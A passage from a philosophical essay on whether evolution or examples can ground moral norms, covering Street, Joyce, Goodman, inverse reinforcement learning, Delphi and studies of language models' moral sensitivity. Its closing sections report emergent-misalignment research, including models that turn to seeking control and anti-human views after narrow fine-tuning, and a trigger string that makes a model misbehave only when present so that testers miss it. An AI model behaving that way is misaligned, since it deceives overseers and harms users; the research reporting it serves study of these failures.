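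The reply that selection determines how the entries should be marked, so we aren't free to mark them as we like, assumes that whatever helps a lineage survive is right. That is a claim about what ought to be done. *ACI#5* makes the more modest claim that precedents are the most reliable source for finding the right thing to do "for an agent's existence". If "right" means only "likely to keep the agent or its lineage in existence", survival is relevant evidence, though weaker than Pyinya thinks. The burglar's descendants could accept that burglary was right in this sense and still ask whether they should take it up.

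## Whether facts about survival can tell anyone what to do

When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs that another male fathered. Suppose he will hold the pride for 30 months, pregnancy lasts 4 months, and a lioness with newborn cubs will not mate again for 18 months. If he spares her cubs, his own will be 8 months old when the next male arrives and perhaps kills them. If he kills her cubs and she mates with him at once, his own will be 26 months old by then and much safer. Males that kill will therefore tend to leave more surviving offspring, so the behaviour could spread.

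Most people would condemn a man who killed his stepchildren, even if it increased his reproductive success. Under ACI, which treats what surviving ancestors did as right, a lion that kills cubs is following a good precedent. Anyone who thinks evolution supplies norms has to say whether the lion ought to kill the cubs, and whether people who had evolved as lions did ought to do the same.

### What Hume and Moore rule out

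The is-ought gap comes from *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where Hume complained that writers on morality cross it without explaining the step. With lions, the step would be:

1. Killing unrelated cubs helped male lions to leave more offspring.
2. Therefore, male lions ought to kill unrelated cubs.

Someone could accept the first claim and deny the second without contradicting herself. The argument would be valid if we added that every animal ought to do whatever helps it leave more offspring. But that is itself a claim about what ought to be, and no study of lions could establish it. (Logicians can derive an "ought" in trivial ways. If lions kill cubs, it follows that either lions kill cubs or everyone should give to charity, but this gives nobody a reason to give.)

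Under Hume's argument, biology can still be relevant to ethics. A person who already believes in treating people fairly may learn from genetics that a supposed difference between races does not exist. This finding helps her apply an "ought" that comes from her own values.

The argument also leaves open the possibility that goodness simply is some natural fact, in which case a claim about what is good would already be a claim about what is. G. E. Moore tried to exclude this in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with what philosophers call the *open question argument*:

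1. If "good" meant the same as some description of nature, nobody who understood both could sensibly ask whether something that fits the description is good.
2. For every such description, people who understand it can sensibly ask this.
3. Therefore, "good" does not mean the same as any description of nature.

Someone who knows what "good" means can still wonder whether it is good to have many descendants, whereas nobody who knows what "bachelor" means can wonder whether bachelors are married. Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher and one of Moore's targets, thought that evolution leads towards "more evolved" forms of life and that more evolved conduct is better. Moore's argument works against anyone who takes "better" to mean "more evolved". Darwin's theory doesn't help Spencer either because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, under that theory evolution isn't heading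 anywhere.

Moore also concluded that goodness is not a natural property, but his argument doesn't prove this. People who understood the word "water" could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. A naturalist, who thinks that moral facts are natural facts, can therefore agree with Moore about the meaning of "good" and still hope to discover what goodness is. But chemists had a reason to identify water with H2O, because its composition explains how it behaves. A naturalist needs a comparable reason to identify goodness with a natural property, and must also explain why facts about that property should guide anyone's choices.

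### Natural facts that might be moral facts

The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that we judge a living thing by how its kind lives. A wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. People also depend on one another, and they could not live as human beings do if nobody kept promises. Someone who breaks promises carelessly therefore has a defect in her will. On Foot's view, a description of how wolves live already implies a standard for wolves, so no further step is needed to get from the facts to the standard.

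By this standard, a male lion that spares another male's cubs seems to be a defective lion. Foot could accept this, since it implies nothing about people. She would have more difficulty responding if men had evolved to kill their stepchildren. She could answer that human beings can ask whether they have good reason to do what their kind has always done, so living well as a human being includes acting on good reasons. That is plausible, but we can't learn from biology which reasons are good. If we rely on biology alone, we are left with only the functions that natural selection gave our traits, and a trait can spread without benefiting the creature that has it.

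William Harms and William Casebeer rely on selected functions more directly. Harms argued in 2000 that moral claims are signals. He followed Millikan's theory of representation, in which a signal's truth depends on the conditions that explain why its users kept it. An alarm call is true if there is a predator nearby, because such calls helped earlier animals when there was one. "Stealing is wrong" would likewise be true if the conditions that made such signals useful were present. Moral claims could then be objectively true, though only relative to the history of a species. In *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003), Casebeer identified moral facts with facts about human functions, which he derived from recent selection. In *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* (2008), Millum also sketched a biological account of morality's function, and treated that function as a candidate for the natural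 kind that moral realists need in their explanations.

Suppose lions could talk, and a moral rule in favour of killing cubs spread among males because those who followed it left more offspring. By Harms's standard, the rule would be true for them. A biologist could confirm this, but a lioness who learned it would have no reason to give up her cubs. The selected-effect theory can explain what a moral signal is supposed to do without showing that anyone should obey it.

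Cooperation seems a more promising basis for morality than reproductive success. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, in *Evolution and moral realism* (2017), describe true moral beliefs as a "fuel for success" and a map that people use in dealing with one another. A hunter who can tell which ways of dividing a kill are fair, for instance, will probably keep his partners longer than one who can't. If moral facts are partly facts about what makes cooperation work, selection would have tended to favour people who could recognise them. Sterelny and Fraser call this vindication of morality "at most partial", because selection also shaped moral thinking in ways that had nothing to do with truth.

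David Copp similarly grounds moral truths in the codes that would best enable a society to meet its needs, including stable cooperation and peace with its neighbours. This explains why a man shouldn't kill his stepchildren, since nobody could safely live with men who did. But the ancient Romans often abandoned unwanted newborns, and Roman society lasted for centuries. If abandoning them was wrong, the main reason was surely the harm to the infants, who had nothing to offer as partners and could not threaten anyone who excluded them. Facts about cooperation can justify much of morality, but they seem to leave out some people it ought to protect.

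### Street's dilemma for the realist

Some philosophers think that evolution, far from supporting moral facts, gives us a reason to doubt them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs this challenge at realists, who believe that some truths about value do not depend on anybody's attitudes. A realist would say that killing children for advantage is wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful thought. Street's argument runs roughly as follows:

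1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which value judgements people make.
2. If realism is true, that influence either has some relation to the truths about value or has none.
3. If it has none, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it has some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
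5. But a better scientific explanation of our judgements makes no mention of such truths.
6. So the realist must accept either widespread error or a poor scientific explanation.
7. Neither is acceptable, so we should reject realism.

To support the first premise, Street lists judgements that people make in many cultures: that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. She would be surprised to find a culture where people generally held the opposite views, and natural selection explains why.

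Street thinks people inherit what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, rather than these judgements themselves. One such tendency is a parent's feeling that a hungry child calls for food. Chimpanzees and perhaps birds have simpler versions. Culture and reflection can lead people away from these tendencies, but Street thinks that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too. If we had evolved like lions, men would often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's offspring, and women would not have held it against them.

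Street compares selection, if it has no relation to moral truth, to the wind and tides steering a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck.

The realist might prefer to say that selection tracked the truth. On this *tracking account*, parents came to believe that they should feed their children because it is true, and because knowing such truths helped them to reproduce. Street's alternative is the *adaptive link account*. Parents who had this belief fed their children, and children whose parents fed them were more likely to survive. She thinks that this explanation is better in three ways:

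- It is simpler, because it does not need independent truths about value.
- It is clearer. An animal that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but it is obscure how failing to notice a moral truth would harm it.
- It explains more. People also tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is wrong. The adaptive link account can explain this tendency, but the tracking account cannot explain it by saying that outsiders really do matter less.

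A naturalist may object that noticing ordinary facts, such as what keeps a group together, obviously helped our ancestors. Street replies that the same problem then arises for the claim that goodness is identical with those facts rather than others. We test such claims against judgements we are confident about, such as that Hitler was depraved, and selection influenced those judgements too. If the naturalist says instead that our attitudes determine which natural facts are good, Street does not object, because that view is not realist in her sense.

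### Joyce's argument for scepticism

Richard Joyce's argument, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), concerns our capacity to make moral judgements at all. Cooperation often pays in the long run, while cheating pays immediately. Joyce thinks that selection gave people a moral conscience because someone who believes that cheating is wrong is better at resisting the temptation. His argument can be put like this:

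1. Natural selection explains why people have moral concepts, such as fairness and guilt, without supposing that there are any moral truths.
2. Psychology and social history explain how people came to apply those concepts as they do, again without supposing that there are moral truths.
3. If we can explain a belief completely without supposing that it is true, and we have no other evidence for it, we are not justified in holding it.
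4. Therefore, unless we have other evidence, we are not justified in our moral beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with witches. Once we can explain why people believed in witches without supposing that witches existed, we have no reason to keep believing in them.

Joyce concludes that nobody has moral knowledge, but Street thinks we know many things about value and that realism must therefore be the wrong account of what we know.

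Realists can object that Joyce's first two premises assume too much. If there are moral truths, people may hold some of their moral beliefs because they have recognised those truths. Someone may believe that human trafficking is wrong because she sees how much suffering it causes, and a realist will say that the suffering is what makes it wrong. If the realist is right, an explanation of her belief that leaves this out is incomplete. The objection shows that biology alone can't establish Joyce's premises, though it doesn't prove that there are moral truths.

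### Whether selection shaped moral judgements

Most people who have replied to Street and Joyce accept their biological claims, but Arnon Levy and Yair Levy do not. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, they argue that the evidence for Street's first premise is weak and that her examples may be unrepresentative. Many people think racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, though it is hard to see how either belief would help anyone reproduce. Other beliefs, such as the belief that a man may kill his stepchildren, would have helped people reproduce but are rare.

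Street can answer that culture and reflection have overridden the underlying tendencies, but she then needs other evidence that the tendencies exist. She appeals to biological theories of altruism, including *kin selection*. According to this theory, selection favours helping a relative if:

*r* × *B* − *C* > 0

Here *r* is the genetic relatedness of the two animals, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an *r* of 0.5. If giving up some milk lowers a cub's fitness by 2 units and raises its sister's by 3, then *rB* − *C* is 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5, and selection favours keeping the milk. So the theory sometimes predicts conflict within families rather than a general concern for relatives. Levy and Levy also point out that these theories explain behaviour. A lioness can feed her cubs without believing that she ought to.

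They think culture is a more likely source of most moral content. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within a few centuries or even decades, which is too fast for natural selection to explain. Norms against harm and incest are found almost everywhere, but societies disagree about whom one may harm and which relatives are forbidden. Experiments with economic games show similar variation in how people return favours.

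Against Joyce, Levy and Levy see no reason why cooperation would need a special moral sense. People also have to resist temptation when they store food for the winter, and thinking that they really should store it may help them resist. Brain-imaging studies have not found a region that is active in all moral judgements and only in those. If the distinction between moral rules and mere conventions were an adaptation, we might also expect children everywhere to start making it at the same age and to draw the line in the same place, but they do not.

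These objections damage Joyce's argument more than Street's. Attitudes to slavery could change rapidly even if selection had slowly influenced what nearly everyone cares about, such as their children's survival. Street also says that her dilemma isn't really about Darwin. If culture shaped our judgements, we can still ask whether it had any relation to independent moral truths. Levy and Levy reply that it might, because social learning can be sensitive to evidence and consistency, as it is in science. But in Boyd and Richerson's model, punishment can sustain any rule, so cultural success needn't depend on truth. Levy and Levy accept that realists would be better off with their own account of how morality evolved.

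### Whether the match needs a third explanation

The philosophers David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg propose that moral beliefs and moral truths match because of a common factor, much as two clocks may agree because someone set them both by the same radio signal. In Enoch's version, the common factor is that survival and reproduction are good. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that promote survival, and since survival is good, many of those beliefs are true. Moral truths didn't have to influence selection for this to happen.

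It is hard to explain how we know that survival is good. Street objects that a similar argument by Copp relies on the very judgements that selection shaped. If lions learned to reason and took up Enoch's argument, a male might say that fathering many surviving cubs is good, that selection made lions approve of whatever achieves this, and that their approval of killing other males' cubs is therefore reliable. Anyone who rejects the lion's argument but accepts the human version needs to explain why the human version is better.

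Enoch's defenders can reply that people can't check any basic ability without relying on it, just as we test our eyesight by looking at things. But eyesight differs from the belief that survival is good, because our explanation of why animals evolved to see predators depends on there having been predators, while our explanation of why people think survival is good doesn't depend on its being good. The third-factor reply shows that a realist's beliefs could be both evolved and true, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know whether they are true.

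Other realists challenge different parts of the dilemma. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account against its three main objections. T. M. Scanlon's form of realism does without a tracking relation. *Reason monolithism* (2023) agrees that this avoids Street's original dilemma but argues that Scanlon faces another version of it.

### Whether reasoning can correct evolved starting points

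Realists often compare moral knowledge to knowledge of physics, which people developed using more general abilities. On this view, a person can notice a tendency to favour her own group, ask whether it is justified, and reject it.

Street agrees that reflection has changed what people value, but doubts that it can bring them closer to independent truths. People have to rely on other value judgements to assess any one of them. If selection distorted nearly all of these judgements, reflection amounts to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

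How much this matters depends on how bad the starting judgements are. Suppose someone settles a question by following the majority of three of her judgements. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, that falls to about 35 per cent. Real judgements are not independent, but the example shows that reflection can improve a fairly good set of judgements and make a bad set worse. The realist therefore needs some reason to think that ours are fairly good. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Street hasn't shown that they are bad. She assumes that selection has contaminated almost everything, including our reasoning, which is what the realist denies.

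Darwin wrote that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. This suggests that our conscience is an accident of how our ancestors lived. But bees that could reason might ask whether they had good reason to do these things, and some might decide to stop. Realists expect rational bees and humans to come to agree about a good deal, while Street would expect agreement only where they shared enough values to begin with.

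Some philosophers use evolution against particular moral beliefs rather than all of them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that selection explains why people think they have special duties to their families, and that this undermines the belief. They think the same argument doesn't undermine impartial concern for everyone's good, because that concern comes from reason. An evolutionary explanation can be a reason to suspect a judgement, but it can't be enough to refute one, since selection also explains why we think our own pain is bad.

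Debunking arguments may prove too much. Selection presumably also influenced our judgements about what there is reason to *believe*. A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes the common response that Street's argument would make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. Street accepts that her argument may extend this far. The extension is a bigger problem for Joyce, because if no judgement about evidence were justified, nobody would be justified in accepting the evidence for evolution. One way to resist the extension is to note that taking falling temperatures as a reason to expect bad weather helps an animal only if bad weather tends to follow, so selection here seems to have depended on the truth.

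### Values that depend on the valuer

Street concludes that things are valuable because creatures value them. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Then some creatures began to value things, and those that valued their own survival and their offspring tended to last. Selection, along with culture and much else, gave each of us a starting set of values. What is truly valuable for each of us depends on which of those values hold up when we examine each one in light of the others.

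This view is a form of *constructivism*. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends a version based on the practical standpoint, the point of view of a creature that already takes some things to be good or bad. A claim about value is true for that creature if it follows from that standpoint. This explains why our values overlap with what selection favoured without supposing that we evolved to detect independent truths about value. It is also consistent with Hume's point, because the reasoning starts from something the person already values, not from the bare fact that her ancestors survived.

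Physical pain is the hardest case for Street, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. She replies with another dilemma. If pain is just a kind of sensation, a person might come to enjoy it, and then it is hard to see why the sensation alone would give him a reason to make it stop. Patients who have taken certain drugs sometimes report that they still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. But if a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it is inclined to get rid of it, then the badness of pain depends on that inclination.

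On Street's account, even the simplest valuing involves some primitive experience of being pushed or pulled towards an action. If a bacterium has no experiences, nothing is valuable to it, so it makes no mistake about value when it swims towards methyl-aspartate.

People can make such mistakes. Suppose a man inherited an urge to kill his stepchildren. The urge would be one of his attitudes, but he probably also cares about his wife, thinks that children shouldn't suffer for who their father was, and would be horrified if someone killed his own. If he would reject the urge after weighing it against these other attitudes, he ought not to act on it, even if it helped many of his ancestors. Selection gave him both the urge and some of the values that count against it, and the fact that selection favoured the urge is no reason to act on it.

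A reasoning lion might have no such conflict. If he had examined all his values and they still supported killing the cubs, Street would have to say that he was making no mistake by his own standards. Many people will find this hard to accept. A realist can say that the lion is wrong, but then has to explain how we came to know this when he, reasoning just as carefully, did not. Street can still say that we have reason to stop him, because what he is doing is wrong by our values and by the lioness's. But she would deny that there is any fact about whether the lion or the lioness is right, apart from what either of them values.

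## Whether examples settle what to do in a new case

Pyinya's theory needs examples of right action, and an ancestor's survival doesn't show which of its actions were right. Even if we had reliable examples, perhaps because people we trust had judged each one, a learner would still have to work out what the examples imply for a new case. The social view has the same problem, since a group's past corrections don't cover every future case.

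### Many rules fit the same cases

Most people would probably accept these three verdicts:

- Ann promised to help a friend move house but stayed at home to watch a film. This was wrong.
- Ben promised to help a friend move house and did so. This was right.
- Cara promised to meet a friend for lunch but took an injured stranger to hospital instead. This was right.

Suppose Dev promised to meet a friend for lunch but took an injured dog to the vet instead. He acted rightly if relieving serious suffering justifies breaking a promise, but not if only helping another human being does. A less plausible rule, that promises about moving house are binding and promises about lunch are not, also fits all three verdicts.

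We can count the possible rules if we describe each case by its answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the person kept the promise, relieved an injury, helped a human being, and had made a promise about lunch. There are 16 combinations of answers, and each can be right or wrong, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. The verdicts on Ann, Ben and Cara leave 2¹³, or 8,192, of these, and what Dev did is right under exactly half of them. Verdicts on other combinations would eliminate more rules, but the split would stay even until somebody judged a case with the same four answers as Dev's.

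Four questions are also too few to settle every new case. Everyone in the examples promised freely, so a learner can't tell from them whether a promise made at gunpoint is binding.

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that all learning from experience has this problem. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Which word seems simpler depends on which one we grew up using, since someone raised on "grue" would have to mention a date to define "green". Goodman thought that we prefer "green" because people have long used it to make predictions. This explains the preference, but an old habit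 of classification can be a bad one. For example, people who have always judged an injury by the victim's caste would find it natural to judge new cases the same way.

In 1982 Saul Kripke found a more radical problem in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a woman has never added a number as large as 57, her past answers may all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant addition all along. Her past answers don't settle this, and any instruction she gave herself would also need interpreting. On his reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about her alone settles it, and we say that she is adding because she answers new problems as the rest of us do.

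The social view gives an answer in ordinary cases, where a learner has the right rule if she continues from the examples as her community does. But the community may disagree about Dev and the dog, or may never have considered such a case.

### What all of someone's behaviour leaves open

More examples would help with Dev, since someone could eventually judge a case exactly like his. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a gap that remains even if a machine can predict what a person would do in every possible situation.

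They are discussing *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour serves. The machine could then pursue the same ends in new surroundings, or more skilfully than the person does. Researchers usually assume that the person acts optimally, or makes only random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour:

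*p*(*R*) = π

Here π is the person's policy, meaning what she does in each situation. The machine is given π and has to infer both *p* and *R*.

Suppose a man smokes after dinner every evening but never near his children. Let *R* give a score of 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to every alternative. Three accounts fit his behaviour perfectly:

- He is *rational*, with reward function *R*, and always chooses the action with the highest score.
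- He is *anti-rational*, with reward function −*R*. Whatever he does now scores −1 and the alternatives score 0, but he always chooses the lowest score.
- He is *indifferent*. Every action scores 0, and his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted.

Suppose a machine is built to help a man who smokes. If he is rational and smokes because he wants to, the machine would bring him cigarettes. If he is anti-rational and does the opposite of what he wants, it would hide them. If he is indifferent to smoking, it would have no reason to do either. His friends might prefer a fourth account, that he wants to stop but gives in to a craving. Every reward function fits his behaviour, because we can always invent a planner that turns it into the actions he takes.

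*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two scientific theories that make the same predictions. A scientist can use either theory, because the difference never matters in practice. The choice between reward functions does matter, because a helper may do opposite things depending on which one it accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about *regret*, the difference between the best result a machine could have achieved and the one it did achieve. If a machine doesn't know the reward function, then whatever it does, its regret is at least half the worst possible for some reward function.

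Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as in Solomonoff induction, and argue that this doesn't solve the problem:

1. We can work out the man's behaviour from any account that fits it. So no account can be much shorter than a program that simply describes his behaviour.
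2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts add only a short instruction to that program, such as "reward whatever he does". They are therefore among the shortest accounts.
3. A reasonable account must also specify which of his actions were mistakes and how serious they were, so it is probably longer.
4. We can reverse any account by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. This hardly changes its length, so a reasonable account and its opposite are about equally simple.

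To take invented numbers, suppose the rational account takes 1,020 bits and the friends' account takes 1,200. Each extra bit halves an account's weight, so the rational account starts with 2¹⁸⁰ times as much weight. Watching the man for longer would not change this ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

The third step is the least secure. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by evidence that human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product. The fourth step is firmer, though a difference of a few bits can matter. If the minus signs added five bits, the longer account would have 1/32 of the weight of the shorter one. But reversing the reversed account gives back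 the original, so which is longer depends on the programming language.

Asking the man what he wants doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. An anti-rational man who hated smoking might tell us that he loved it. To take him at his word, we have to assume that people usually say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a sensible choice and nobody can learn them from observation alone. They see their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought gap, but they think a few such assumptions, together with enough data, might be sufficient.

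Someone who trusts natural selection might try to supply the missing assumption by treating apparently irrational behaviour as the best choice in the environment where our ancestors evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they think is certainly false. On that view, the couple who use contraception would want children and be very bad at getting them.

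Similarly, we couldn't tell from a complete record of the bacterium's movements in the decoy case whether it was doing badly at seeking food or doing well at seeking whatever binds to its receptors.

A machine that only copied the smoker would not need his reward function, which is an advantage of Pyinya's proposal to follow precedents directly. But the machine would copy his smoking along with his care for his children.

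### How shared biases narrow the choice

People who have seen different examples still agree about a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that these people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Some defenders of learning from examples welcome this conclusion, because a learner with the right biases doesn't need examples that exclude every alternative.

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in the 1990s that people learn morality much as a neural network learns to recognise faces. After the network has been trained on many examples, its internal states cluster around typical cases, or *prototypes*, and it matches each new case to the most similar prototype. On this view, a child learns what lying or cruelty is without a definition. Churchland thought moral disagreements are often about which prototype fits. In a dispute over abortion, for example, one side may see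 the fetus as a small person and the other as an unwanted growth.

Two learners that have seen the same examples can judge a new case differently, because resemblance depends on which features a learner counts and how much weight it gives them. Dev's case differs from Cara's in one of the four answers and from Ann's in two. A learner that gives every answer equal weight will therefore approve of Dev, as it did of Cara. If a learner gives three times as much weight to whether the person helped a human being, Dev's case will be 3 units from Cara's and still 2 from Ann's, so the learner will condemn him.

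Natural selection might have partly determined how much weight people give to different features of a case. If children inherit a tendency to notice injury and distress, they may need only a few examples to learn that these matter more than details such as whether a promise was about lunch. Some of the information about what to do would then come from the learner rather than the examples. Shared weights would explain why people agree, but they wouldn't show that people are right, since ancestors who gave little weight to the suffering of outsiders could have passed on that tendency too.

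Peter Railton, another philosopher, thinks much of this learning requires no special moral faculty. Animals build models of the opportunities and dangers around them, and he argues that people use similar general-purpose learning to find out what helps or harms others and whom they can trust. He suggests that machines could become sensitive to morally relevant features in a similar way. This makes the task look more manageable, since a learner can discover facts about harm and trust. However, a successful con artist also knows what hurts people and what makes them trust him, but gives this knowledge the wrong role in deciding what to do.

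### From a small network to Delphi

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases in which one person killed another or allowed another to die. The cases differed in motive and consequences, and each act was labeled acceptable or unacceptable. He wanted to test Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people can learn to judge moral cases without using principles. Guarini concluded that a network could classify some new cases without using any principle. But he thought that principles best explain how people *reclassify* a case, as when someone compares two of her old verdicts and decides that one was wrong. A learner needs this ability if some of its examples are labeled wrongly, and training a network only to match its labels does not teach it to reject any of them.

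Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, tried learning from examples on a much larger scale, training a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements they had compiled from crowdsourced collections. On examples it had not seen, Delphi gave the expected judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time. Its output also changed with small changes of context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

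So the examples contained enough information for a network to combine familiar considerations in new ways. But the unseen examples came from the same collection as the training examples, and the score measures how well Delphi predicted the judgements in that collection. If researchers had trained Delphi on the judgements of a slaveholding society, it might have predicted that society's other judgements just as well.

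Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that Delphi could at best imitate the people who supplied its data. All its source datasets came at least partly from Reddit, and where the annotators' backgrounds are known, most were white and lived in the United States. The examples also mixed morality with other kinds of advice. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. More fundamentally, Talat and colleagues think average opinion can't replace ethics, because people develop ethics by arguing with accepted views.

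Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a *descriptive* system, which predicts people's judgements and isn't meant to state moral truths. They follow the philosopher John Rawls in treating common judgements as one source of ethics and letting principles of justice sometimes overrule them. Delphi supplies only the common judgements. Talat and colleagues reply that giving a verdict on a new situation already amounts to telling people what they ought to do. This seems right about how people would use Delphi, but it isn't an objection to using the same data to study what people think.

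### Whether language models notice what matters

Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's low score as evidence that machines need explicit moral lessons. Later language models learned to discuss moral problems fluently from general text and feedback on their answers, so researchers now ask how much moral understanding this fluency reflects.

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues gave 12 published moral scenarios to six language models and to members of the public. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers on five skills, including how well each answer identified the morally important features. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill. The results imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's identification of those features to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

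The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that left out morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. People would prefer the answer from the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only about 41 per cent of the time. The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so either they have no special skill at this or the judges couldn't recognise it.

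Eight newer models performed better on a larger test. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked each model to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then repeated the cases with unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat conversations added. A separate program measured how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The models' lists for the same case with and without the additions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not which kinds. A much smaller model, included as a check, did far worse.

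A model can be consistently wrong and still pass a test of whether its answers stay the same when irrelevant details are added. If it never mentioned animal suffering, adding such details would not change that. Kilov and colleagues accept that this stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't prove that a model has it.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared models with philosophers more directly. An earlier project had asked philosophers to write checklists of what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider. Three leading models scored only 68 to 72 per cent when a judge marked their ordinary analyses against these checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' checklists captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had included.

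This suggests that models can identify more moral considerations than their ordinary analyses include. But four much smaller models captured 81.2 to 86.2 per cent, and two of them beat one of the leading models, although their ordinary analyses scored below 60. Listing considerations may be easy for a system trained on a great deal of text, and a long enough list will include most of those a philosopher lists. Zhu and Lazar distinguish writing a checklist from organising the considerations into a reasonable answer.

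Models may be less reliable at weighing considerations than at recognising them. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues used stories from the same study and found that the features models named stayed much the same. The two tests measured different things, so models might recognise the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

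Even when a model gives a good answer, it may be imitating the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they also point out that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model trained on the writings of people who disagree may have learned many ways to continue the examples without settling on one.

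### What a model learns from narrow bad examples

A model's behaviour after training on a few kinds of example can show how it extends them to new cases. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained them further, on examples of computer code with security flaws. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models learned to write insecure code, but also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code and became more likely to promote anti-human views. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Training on very similar examples that contained no misbehaviour did not produce it.

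The rule "write insecure code" would have fitted the examples perfectly, but the models' behaviour fitted a broader rule, closer to "act badly", even though the examples contained no opinions about human beings. For this to happen, a model must already have represented insecure code and hostility to humans as similar in some way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would behave on particular questions afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that researchers have found similar patterns of activity linked to misbehaviour in separately trained models, and that changing these patterns changes the models' behaviour.

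This supports Churchland's idea that learners group cases by resemblance and don't just memorise them. It is also partly encouraging, because a model that connects one kind of bad conduct with others may connect different kinds of good conduct too. But the cases a model groups together don't always resemble each other morally. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats such answers as signs of malice.

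The misbehaviour also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. It describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

Models can also learn rules as artificial as Goodman's. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 requests that contained an odd string of characters and were answered with insecure code, and 6,000 ordinary requests that were answered with secure code. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and acceptable answers otherwise. Anyone who tested it only without the string would have concluded it had learned to behave well.

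### The same behaviour under a different description

Tan and colleagues also changed what a model learned without changing the behaviour in its examples. They first trained a model on answers to mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did both in other conversations. Next, they added a sentence to the start of each example, telling the model that it always speaks in Spanish. After training on these examples, the model answered in English when the sentence was left out, but still often used capitals.

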